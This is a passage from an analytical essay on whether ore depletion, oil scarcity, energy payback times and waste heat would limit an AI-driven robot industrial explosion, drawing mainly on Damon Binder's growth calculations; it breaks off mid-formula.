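| Local bans on data centres | Politics | Lower bills for residents, or other sites | None |
| China's shortage of AI chips | Politics and technology | Chinese memory factories and better chips, or an end to export controls | None |
| Sulphuric acid, helium and gallium | War and export controls | Open shipping routes and new suppliers | Little or none |
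| Copper | Geology, accidents, tariffs and slow investment | Repairs and mine expansions, then new mines | Moderate |

Factory capacity responds most readily to money, though manufacturers hesitate to expand if they fear the boom will end before a new plant has paid for itself. Permits and politics respond less reliably, since a government could approve a power line in a month or leave it in court for ten years, and developers can't always change the outcome by spending more.

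Only the constraint on copper supply has an appreciable geological cause. Average ore grades have fallen by 40 per cent since 1991, and the last decade accounts for only 5 per cent of the copper discoveries of the past 35 years. Expanding an existing mine costs 65 per cent more per unit of capacity than it did in 2020. Ore quality could not have declined enough since then to cause most of that increase, but poorer deposits do make every new project more expensive.

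The sums needed are modest compared with what AI companies spend. The IEA estimates that copper mining and refining will need about $310 billion of investment through 2040. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Less than half of their 2026 investment could cover all the copper investment needed through 2040. But exploration and permits would still take years, however much the companies spent, so for most of the next decade AI will get its copper mainly from expanded mines and by outbidding other users.

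Capital could become a more serious limit than copper if AI development needs ever more chips. Epoch AI puts AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of world output, and thinks much faster chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Seven more doublings would take that investment above current world output.

The IEA says that data centre projects have grown too large for technology companies to fund alone, so construction now depends on capital markets and the wider economy. Expensive energy could therefore also stop investment in the way Biteau describes, by causing a slump. Yet in April 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz blockaded, the IEA still expected technology companies' investment to rise by three-quarters that year.

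## How much would depletion slow an economy run by robots?

A large AI data centre needs a few thousand tonnes of copper, which its owner can easily afford. An economy in which robots build more robots would need new mines, smelters and power stations each time it doubled in size. So someone who accepts that AI will arrive on time can still argue that depletion would stop the industrial explosion that might follow.

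Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described this explosion in 2025 as having three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, until factories can build more factories without people. Much later, very small machines, or nanotechnology, do most of the building. They tentatively estimated that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it, the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

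They guessed that resources would not be a bottleneck, because greater efficiency, substitution and better mining have always got around shortages before. One reader replied that for most of history people lived close to the limit of what their land could feed, so shortages did hold growth back. The record since industrialisation is better, but output then took decades to double, so that record does not show that mining could keep up if output doubled every year.

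In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Damon Binder tries to calculate how much depletion would matter. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, first calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if ores and fuels stayed as easy to extract as they are now, then repeats the calculation with extraction made harder.

### How to calculate a maximum growth rate

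Binder starts from input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other official figures give the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection came within a couple of percentage points.

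A simple example shows how such figures yield a growth rate. Suppose a factory that makes factory equipment owns $100 million of equipment and produces another $160 million a year. It trades $90 million of that for materials and power, and keeps $10 million to replace what wears out. The remaining $60 million can go into expansion, so the factory grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. It can grow faster only if it needs less equipment or fewer materials for each unit of output.

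For a whole economy, the same accounting gives

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each of 398 industries. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at the rate *g*. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. The equation leaves nothing for people to consume, though Binder adds consumption later.

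Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder otherwise keeps the methods and materials in the American tables for 2017 and assumes no new inventions.

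If plants ran as they do now, the maximum growth rate would be 0.56 a year. If they ran day and night with pauses for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation, it would be 0.79, and the economy would double in under 11 months. Most of the results below start from this higher figure. With free labour, present working hours and coarser data, the method gives similar rates for 16 rich countries, from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54.

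In Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. His later article understates this effect when it says that even such an increase would make no significant difference. The economy would still double in 18 months, however.

Full automation is a much bigger assumption. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation speeds up growth very slowly, because output depends on "weak links", the tasks that people still do. Binder replies that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one. The freed workers would need the right skills, but retraining them is easier than raising a new generation. If Jones and Tonetti are right, a shortage of labour would slow an industrial explosion however rich the ore was.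 To test the depletion argument separately, we have to assume that robots can do all the work.

### What poorer ore would cost

Binder models depletion as a rise in the capital intensity of mining, meaning that each tonne of metal takes more trucks, mills and shafts to produce. He assumes that capital intensity is inversely proportional to ore grade.

For copper, he reasons that nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, so building a second copy of everything that exists would take about another 800 million tonnes. The table shows how the grade of the next ore mined would fall from about 0.5 per cent as the economy grew.

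| Size of economy | Copper mined since the beginning, if use grows in proportion | Ore grade | Capital needed per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| Five times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| Ten times | 8 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Binder then raises the capital intensity of one group of mines at a time and recalculates the maximum growth rate, which starts at 0.788 a year.

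| What becomes harder to extract | Growth rate if capital needs double | If they rise fivefold | If they rise 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.643 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.233 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.166 |

Metals make little difference because mines account for a small part of the capital in an economy. Even if copper and the metals next to it in the table took 20 times as much capital to extract, the doubling time would lengthen by only about two weeks. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to become two to three times as capital-intensive over the first several doublings, and iron about one and a half times. Together these changes would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, adding roughly eight days to the doubling time.

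The estimates of how fast ore grades would fall are less reliable. An economy ten times today's size would need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper if copper use grew in proportion. Binder cites estimates that only 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain in the ground, including undiscovered deposits. An economy five times today's size would need another 3.2 billion tonnes, while identified deposits hold 2.1 billion. Binder grants that his extrapolation probably fails for a tenfold economy, where the ore grade also nears Skinner's barrier.

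Ore might also worsen sooner than the economy's overall size suggests. In the mix of industries that grows fastest, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and the share of basic metals is 11 times today's. Binder calls the doubling of the whole economy a rough proxy for how quickly ore worsens. The calculation also includes the extra capital that mines need as ore gets poorer, but not the extra energy. This omission is minor for copper, since producing it uses a small part of the world's energy.

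Within a few doublings, a robot economy would have to replace copper in much of its wiring, most obviously with aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper. Since aluminium ore is practically unlimited, the price of aluminium limits how much damage a copper shortage could do.

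Some rarer metals would be more troublesome. Dysprosium, which keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, always occurs mixed with other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners would have to dig up and process 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material. Binder estimates that this would make dysprosium seven times as capital-intensive to produce in an economy ten times as large. Robots contain many motors, and ferrite magnets, the common alternative, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

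Iridium is even scarcer. Mines produce 7 or 8 tonnes a year, and one type of equipment for making hydrogen needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. Even if all the iridium went to this equipment, manufacturers could build no more than 20 gigawatts a year. An older type needs no iridium. In both cases, switching to another design reduces performance somewhat but does not stop growth.

### Oil would run short first

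Oil poses a different problem because people burn it, so Binder estimates how much oil went into making today's buildings and machines.

1. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable.
2. Roughly a quarter of world output goes into buildings and equipment, and the industries that make them use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average.
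3. Binder concludes that about a third of all the oil, or some 500 billion barrels, went into today's capital stock.
4. A second copy would take another 500 billion barrels, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport and other uses while people and robots built it.

Doubling the capital stock would thus take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil. That is possible, but it would use up half to two-thirds of what remains and leave only expensive oil. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, far more than the recoverable oil left on the planet.

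Oil production would fall short of demand before the oil itself ran out. The world produces about 37 billion barrels a year, so extracting 700 to 1,000 billion would take 19 to 27 years at the present rate. If the economy doubled in four or five years, producers would have to average four to seven times today's output. The economy would therefore have to move away from oil during the first doubling of an industrial explosion.

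A reader of the series thought the estimate was too high because steelworks and power stations mostly burn coal and gas, and also noted that companies already make liquid fuel from both on a commercial scale. Binder replied that his figures describe today's production methods and that plenty of substitutes exist. Gas could support growth to about eight or ten times today's capital stock. Coal has no geological limit that matters here, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

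### The growth penalty of going electric

To estimate the effect of abandoning fossil fuels, Binder replaces every fuel purchase in the tables with electricity. One unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, so electricity demand rises by only 42 per cent. But solar farms and batteries require more capital than the power stations they replace, and robots have to build that capital before it produces anything.

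| Source of all energy | Maximum growth rate at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as easy to extract as now | 0.79 | |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Solar power with batteries reduces the growth rate by more than 40 per cent even at 2030 costs, a much larger penalty than the one for metals. The reader who had questioned the oil estimate also objected that four hours of batteries could not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Factories could shut down at night instead, but the starting figure of 0.79 depends on running them around the clock.

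Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the economy could grow faster than this suggests, because companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive. Robots need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. It would also be worthwhile to build cheap equipment that wears out soon, because an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, and a machine that lasted that long would produce a negligible share of the economy's output for almost all of its life. With such changes, and some older methods that used more workers and less machinery, Binder's central estimate of the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

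He did not recalculate depletion for this faster economy. Older methods also have another problem, because a 1947 recipe for producing any fuel or mineral would be based on the deposits of 1947, which were easier to extract.

Switching to solar power removes much of the extra speed. In a later part of the series, Binder models an economy without offices or anything else that only human workers need. Its maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year with present fuels but 0.48 with solar power, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. At today's costs, a solar power industry needs 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself and its supply chain, so no economy that depends on it can grow faster than 0.64 a year, however efficient its other factories are. Binder has also designed a far lighter solar power system that would raise this limit, but it needs technology that nobody yet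 makes at scale.

### Adding delays and consumption

A half-finished factory produces nothing, and this delay matters a lot in a fast-growing economy. Binder assumes that capital invested in buildings waits six months on average before it is useful, and capital invested in equipment waits one month. A building that takes a year to finish has an average wait of about six months, because some materials go in at the start and others just before it opens. He then assumes that people consume part of the output, and sets the amount with a standard economic formula that weighs consumption now against more consumption later.

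| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and chips replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction take twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Building delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The doubled cost of extraction in the second row represents both poorer ore and the switch to renewable power. But Binder's own growth rate for solar power with batteries at 2030 costs is 0.45 a year, well below 0.70. If delays and consumption reduced 0.45 in the same proportions, growth would fall to just under 0.4 a year with delays alone and about 0.2 with both. The economy would double in about 1.8 years without consumption and in a little over three years with it. Binder's later article gives an electrified economy a doubling time nearer two years than one, which is close to the 1.8 years.

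On these numbers, depletion could roughly halve the speed of an industrial explosion, almost entirely because the economy would have to stop using oil and gas. Doubling every three years would still be about ten times as fast as growth over the past half-century.

### The first few years

All the rates so far describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from today's American economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but little machinery. A program chooses which industries to expand at every moment, without letting consumption fall below its current level. The best plan is to first expand machinery and metals, both of which double within months, and then use them to build everything else.

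Energy grows the slowest of the industries that matter because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Everything else uses energy, so Binder takes energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how long energy output takes to double and to quadruple.

| Largest share of output reinvested | Average building delay | Time to double | Time to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
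| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. If plants run day and night, the model economy has tens of millions of robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

A slow start matters for depletion because miners then have to supply less metal at once. To double the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined, mines would have to produce about 35 times their current annual output of 23 million tonnes if they had only one year to do it. No plausible investment could raise output that much. At today's output, the stock of copper in use can grow by only about 3 per cent a year.

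A robot economy would begin small, though. Suppose the first robots and their factories contain 1 per cent of the copper in use, or 8 million tonnes. Doubling them takes another 8 million tonnes, about four months of world mine output. The next doubling takes 16 million tonnes, and the one after that 32 million, which is more than mines now produce in a year. Robot builders could therefore double their stock about twice by outbidding other buyers for copper. After that, mining would have to grow nearly as fast as the robots did.

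The problem remains even if the expansion is spread over several years. If the amount of copper in use doubled in 4.3 years, as energy output would, mines would have to average about eight times today's output over that period. To reach that average from today's 23 million tonnes a year, they would have to double production every 11 months, starting immediately. If the robot economy needed only half as much copper, because it built factories instead of houses, mine output would still have to double every 15 months. By comparison, S&P Global forecasts that output in 2030 will be less than a fifth above today's.

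The planner in Part 2 can expand mining this fast because the model treats a mine like any other capital. Once a mine has its money and machinery, it produces metal after the same short delay as a new car plant produces cars. This part of the series also assumes that the ore does not get worse. The model keeps net trade at its present level, so the additional American production has to come from American mines and factories. In a real expansion, the United States could import more metal, but only by competing with other countries for the same limited output.

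### Mines take longer than factories

A new copper mine takes about 17 years from discovery to production, while Binder's delays last months. How much this difference matters depends on whether rapid growth is already under way.

In an economy growing steadily at rate *g*, capital that waits *T* years before producing anything costs *e*^(*gT*) times as much as capital that produces immediately, because it could have multiplied elsewhere in the meantime. Building a mine and starting production takes about 2.6 years. If spending is spread evenly, the average wait is 1.3 years, and at a growth rate of 0.6 the mine costs about 2.2 times as much. According to Binder's table of mining costs, this would barely slow the economy. An average wait of five years would multiply the cost by 20 and, if it applied to all metal mines, lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.6. The years of exploration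 and study before construction matter less, since they use little capital and a planner who knows growth is coming can begin early.

The mines needed in the third year of an industrial explosion would have to be under construction when it began. But companies open mines to meet the demand they expect, which today means growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody would have started the extra mines early. In Part 2, each extra year of average delay adds about three years to the time energy output takes to double for the first time. If that relationship held for longer delays, an average delay of two years would mean the first doubling took about nine years.

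Part 3 gives mines and chip factories their own delays, but it counts only the time physical work takes at the fastest speeds shown to be possible. Binder assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delays. He also leaves out order backlogs, reasoning that a transformer takes only three months to make and that longer waits come from the queue of customers. Leaving out backlogs is sensible for a mature robot economy, which would have enough transformer factories, but too generous for the first years, when a surge in orders would create them.

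Expanding existing mines and developing known deposits would supply some copper in much less than 17 years, but probably couldn't immediately start doubling world copper output every 11 months. Mining delays could therefore plausibly add several years to Binder's transition while hardly changing the growth rate afterwards. Faster substitution of aluminium would shorten the delay.

### Chips, gold and silver

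One reader of Part 1 expected advanced chip production, not metal, to be the main bottleneck, since chip factories are extremely complex and take years to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for long building times by building more factories at once. The reader still doubted that money alone could expand such a complex industry so quickly. Binder conceded that he had not looked into it in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chipmaking with a larger industry.

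The answer depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which could plausibly fall anywhere within four orders of magnitude. At the middle of that range, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building, replaces about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing, the cost would be $3.3 million per worker regardless of how much silicon is in the ground, and Binder accepts that this could slow growth severely. He expects the cost of running AI to keep falling, so the obstacle would not last.

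Gold and silver are a better test of depletion. A reader calculated that extracting as much of them from ordinary rock as companies produce now would cost more than the whole world economy produces. The reader added that people would cut back long before that point, but that gold is fairly important in electronics. Binder's metal-by-metal estimates cover neither gold nor silver, and his growth calculation groups them with iron, so it would not reveal a shortage of either.

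The danger of running short of gold is modest, because jewellery and vaults hold far more of it than electronics makers use in a year, and owners would sell some if the price rose high enough. Silver could be a bigger problem, because solar panels use a lot of it and a robot economy would need a great many panels. But most silver is a by-product of mining other metals, so its supply would grow as those mines expanded.

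### Prices, planners and permits

A critic of Davidson and Hadshar argued that robot factories would still need raw materials, and that the price of those materials would soar as soon as the factories began to multiply. Binder also expects prices to rise. He thinks physical goods will become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and that the higher prices will bring idle factories back into use.

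Mines respond more slowly. In the past, when stronger demand raised the copper price by 10 per cent, output rose by about 4 per cent in the same year. If that ratio held for large changes, the price would have to rise to nearly six times its starting level to double output within a year. Robot builders might well pay that. Even if expensive materials raised the cost of a robot from $30,000 to $150,000, it would pay for itself in seven months if its work were worth $30 an hour, though that value would fall as robots became common.

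High prices would thus hurt other buyers more than they would slow the robots. Binder's planner protects today's level of consumption, but a market would not guarantee it. People who had to compete with robot factories for copper, fuel and building materials could become poorer during the first years of the boom, even as total output grew.

The planner also knows what every industry will need years ahead and never waits for a permit. Real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others. Binder uses a simpler model to show that the expansion does not require the whole economy's resources. If investors put 13 per cent of national output a year into a self-reproducing robot sector, total output doubles in about five years, and if they put in only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. The difference is only about seven years because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting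 its own output. However, this model assumes that the sector can always get the materials it needs, and the depletion argument is that it could not.

Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because if one country forbids the robots, another can allow them and soon have a much larger industrial base. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode about the series, describes roughly annual doubling as the result under heavy regulation. The calculations don't support that, since they either assume short building delays or leave out regulatory time altogether. Competition between countries is also a weaker argument for mines than for factories, because a robot factory can go almost anywhere, while a copper mine has to go where the copper is, and the government there can refuse.

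Poorer ore and scarce oil lower the maximum growth rate only from a doubling every year to one every two or three years, which is still too fast to support the claim that depletion makes an industrial explosion impossible. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the EA Forum, commented that the analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. He is right, because these are maximum rates, and governments, investors and voters will decide how close an economy comes to them.

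## How soon would fast growth reach the limits of the planet?

An economy that doubles every two or three years becomes about a thousand times larger in 20 to 30 years. Even if depletion cannot prevent an industrial explosion, the explosion must end eventually. How soon it ends depends on how fast the energy supply can grow and on how much energy and material the earth can provide.

### Energy payback time as a speed limit

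A power system can grow only as fast as it supplies the energy to build more of itself. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so that its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, their number can grow by at most a tenth a day. In general,

*g* ≤ 1/*T*

where *g* is the growth rate and *T* the payback time. The panels in the example could double no faster than about once a week, and neither could an economy that depended on them.

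Today's silicon panels in a large solar farm take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so their number cannot double in much less than eight months. Binder estimates that a whole economy using today's techniques could double at most about once a year, and less often with solar power. But most of a panel's weight helps it survive 25 years outdoors, which is of little use if the number of panels doubles every few months. Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last a single year.

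The panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. It converts sunlight using two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, a square metre would deliver about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Making that square metre takes about 4 MJ, which it would generate in little more than a day.

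Most of the energy goes into the equipment around the panel. The table shows the payback time for a system with overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line.

| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Time to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

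These figures leave out the factories. Normally a factory's own energy cost hardly matters, because it is spread over decades of production. In an economy growing at a rate *g*, however, the average factory has been running for only about 1/*g*, so each product carries a larger share of that cost. Binder's estimates for 36 industrial processes add up to

*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

with time in days. The fastest possible growth is where *g* equals 1/*T*, at about 5.4 per cent a day. The payback time is then nearly 19 days, and the system doubles in 13. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories and process materials lengthens this to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days lost at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

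The factory estimates are rough. The AI model Claude produced many of them, including construction times of only two to three weeks for most plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* cites a Tesla car factory in Shanghai that took 168 days to build as an example of the best current practice. With 168 days, the formula above gives a doubling time of about a month, so slower construction would not change the conclusion much.

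The technology is less certain. Perovskite cells with two light-absorbing layers have reached 28 per cent efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on the scale required, and a film this thin would have to survive a year of weather. The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust again when they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the electricity used to charge them, and their catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests so far.

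A power supply that doubles in weeks also would not make the rest of the economy grow that fast. In Binder's tables for today's machinery, completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steelworks would then be the slowest to reproduce. Robots and chips have even longer supply chains, and Binder has not worked out how fast redesigned versions of those could grow. The limit of ten days to a month therefore applies only to the power industry and is not a forecast for the whole economy.

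### Which elements run short first

The world uses energy at an average rate of nearly 20 terawatts (TW). Binder compares the materials his solar power system would need at that scale, and at much larger ones, with the amounts known to be in the ground. Quantities below are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW (all land covered) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
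| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | At most 0.19 | Not given |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | Not given |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | At least 260,000 |

Caesium and iodine reserves would run out at 60 to 70 TW, less than two doublings from today. Tin and nickel reserves would last until about 500 TW, and copper reserves until about 1,100 TW.

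The perovskite contains caesium, iodine and tin. Binder thinks engineers could design a version without caesium, and the sea contains a great deal of iodine. Tin is also used in a thin layer that carries current out of the cell, where titanium dioxide can do the same job. If none of these replacements worked, manufacturers could go back to silicon, which is practically unlimited, but they would lose much of the speed because silicon panels take much more energy to make.

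Copper is mostly in the cables and converters, and aluminium could replace much of it. Binder expects copper to run short only after panels have covered most of the world's land. That is true only if miners find and extract nearly all of the 3.5 billion tonnes thought to lie in undiscovered deposits. The 1.5 billion tonnes of identified resources would run out at about 1,700 TW, when panels covered less than 30 per cent of the land. The table also leaves out the copper in the machines that would use the electricity, so shortages would begin earlier.

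Yearly supply would be a problem well before any of these stocks ran out. The world produces only about 35,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so producing the 1.6 million tonnes needed for a system of today's size would take more than 40 years at that rate. Anyone building this design would first have to expand iodine production enormously.

### The seabed, the sea, common rock and scrap

Miners have barely touched several other large sources of metal, though some of these take far more energy to exploit than others.

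Potato-sized lumps of metal oxide, called nodules, lie on the floor of the deep ocean. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific, holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of them. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, these contain 270 million tonnes of nickel, 230 million of copper and 50 million of cobalt. The nickel alone would be enough for Binder's 1,000 TW solar power system. The copper would last only ten years at the present rate of mining, although the nodules are 1.1 per cent copper, about twice the concentration in the average ore on land.

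Machines would collect the nodules at a depth of 4 to 6 kilometres and pump them to a ship. Lifting a tonne of nodules 5 kilometres takes at most about 50 megajoules, or less than 5 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of copper. Producing a tonne of copper from ordinary ore with 0.5 per cent copper takes about 53 GJ in total. Processing nodules would use much more energy than lifting them, because the metals are dispersed through the oxide and a mill cannot float them off as it does with copper sulphides. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially by 2025, mainly because the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, had not finished its rules.

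Seawater could supply iodine for a tolerable amount of energy. It holds about 0.065 grams of iodine per tonne, so a kilogram requires more than 15,000 tonnes of water. Raising that much water by 10 metres takes about 1.5 GJ. Binder's system needs about 0.09 grams of iodine per watt, so the pumping would add roughly a day and a half to the ten days the system takes to generate the energy used to build it. Real pumps waste energy and no process would catch all the iodine, but even if extraction took three times as much energy, the system could still double within weeks.

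Seawater is not a practical source of copper, since a tonne of it contains only about a quarter of a milligram. Pumping enough water to obtain a tonne of copper would take several thousand times as much energy as mining a tonne on land. The entire ocean also holds less copper than present reserves on land.

Common rock holds far more copper, but at grades below Skinner's barrier. If his factor of 100 to 1,000 is right, each tonne would take 5,300 to 53,000 GJ, and replacing the output of today's copper mines would take between one-fifth and twice the world's current energy use. An economy with 50 times as much energy could easily extract today's quantity of copper from common rock, but not 50 times that quantity, so it would still have to use much less copper per unit of output.

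Recycling saves energy, most of all with aluminium, where melting scrap takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make new metal. But it cannot supply much of the material for a growing economy. If production doubles every year and machines last 20 years, the machines now being scrapped were made when production was a millionth of today's. Recycling becomes important when growth slows. A 1,000 TW power system that lasts one year contains 884 million tonnes of copper, which recyclers would have to recover every year. Losing 5 per cent of it each year would mean mining 44 million tonnes to replace it, almost twice what mines produce now. Binder's short-lived design therefore suits a fast-growing economy, but that economy would have to switch to durable equipment as it approached its final size.

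### Thirteen doublings

About 170,000 TW of sunlight reaches the earth, 8,500 times as much energy as people use. Energy use would reach that level after about 13 doublings, since 2^13 is about 8,200. Murphy made this point using a growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year, which is close to the historical average for energy and multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, it would take about 400 years for people to use as much energy as the earth receives from the sun.

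| Limit | Power | Doublings from 20 TW | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if use doubles every three years | Years if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times today's use | 1,000 TW | 5.6 | 170 | 17 | 6 |
| Binder's panels on all land | 6,000 TW | 8.2 | 250 | 25 | 8 |
| All sunlight reaching the earth | 170,000 TW | 13 | 390 | 39 | 13 |
| The sun's whole output | 380 trillion TW | 44 | 1,330 | 132 | 44 |

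A faster-growing economy would reach each limit sooner, but it would be the same size when it got there. If an economy doubled its energy use every year, it would need solar panels on all the land in about eight years, when it would be using about 300 times as much energy as today.

Fusion would not raise these limits by much. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that the deuterium in the oceans, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, the deuterium would run out in under 150 years, and heat from the reactors would make the earth uninhabitable long before then.

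### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a car, a furnace or a computer. The energy in coal, oil and nuclear fuel would stay locked up if nobody used it, so using it adds to the heat the sun supplies. The earth then warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. This warming is separate from the greenhouse effect and would happen even if power stations emitted no carbon.

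Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for small amounts of warming:

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × *Q*/[*S*(1 − *A*)]

Here *T*₀ is the present surface temperature (about 288 kelvin), and *Q* is the waste heat per square metre of the earth's surface. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,360 watts per square metre), and *A* is the share of that sunlight the earth reflects (about 0.3). Each watt of waste heat per square metre therefore warms the surface by about 0.3 °C.

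This is probably too low, because the formula leaves out effects such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Greenhouse gases from human activity now add about 2.7 watts per square metre. The formula gives 0.8 °C of warming for that amount, but the world has already warmed by at least 1.2 °C. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the world by about 3 °C, or nearly 0.8 °C per watt. The last column below uses that figure.

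| Energy use, none of it from sunlight | Waste heat per square metre | Warming by the simple formula | Warming with climate feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 watts | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 500 TW | 1.0 watts | 0.3 °C | 0.8 °C |
| 1,000 TW | 2.0 watts | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 2,000 TW | 3.9 watts | 1.2 °C | 3.0 °C |

Waste heat is negligible today, but it would become dangerous after six or seven doublings, about half as many as it would need to match all the sunlight reaching Earth. Published projections for ordinary growth show a real but distant problem. Balbi and Lingam cite climate models in which waste heat adds up to about 1 °C of warming over the next century, and a cruder estimate by Eric Chaisson of about 10 °C in 350 years.

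Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but they still add some because they are usually darker than the ground. If bare desert absorbs 70 of every 100 units of sunlight and a panel absorbs 90, the panel adds 20 units of heat. Binder's panels would turn about 20 of the 100 units into electricity, so in a desert they would add about one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. Panels on dark ground or water would add hardly any heat. A nuclear power station releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

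People could offset some of the warming by making the earth reflect more sunlight. Absorbing 1 per cent less would offset about 1,200 TW of waste heat. But this would also leave less light for crops and solar panels, and countries would have to agree on how much to reflect.

The boiling point of water is a less useful limit, though writers on the subject often choose it. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time to reach any limit as

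*t* = *k*/*r*

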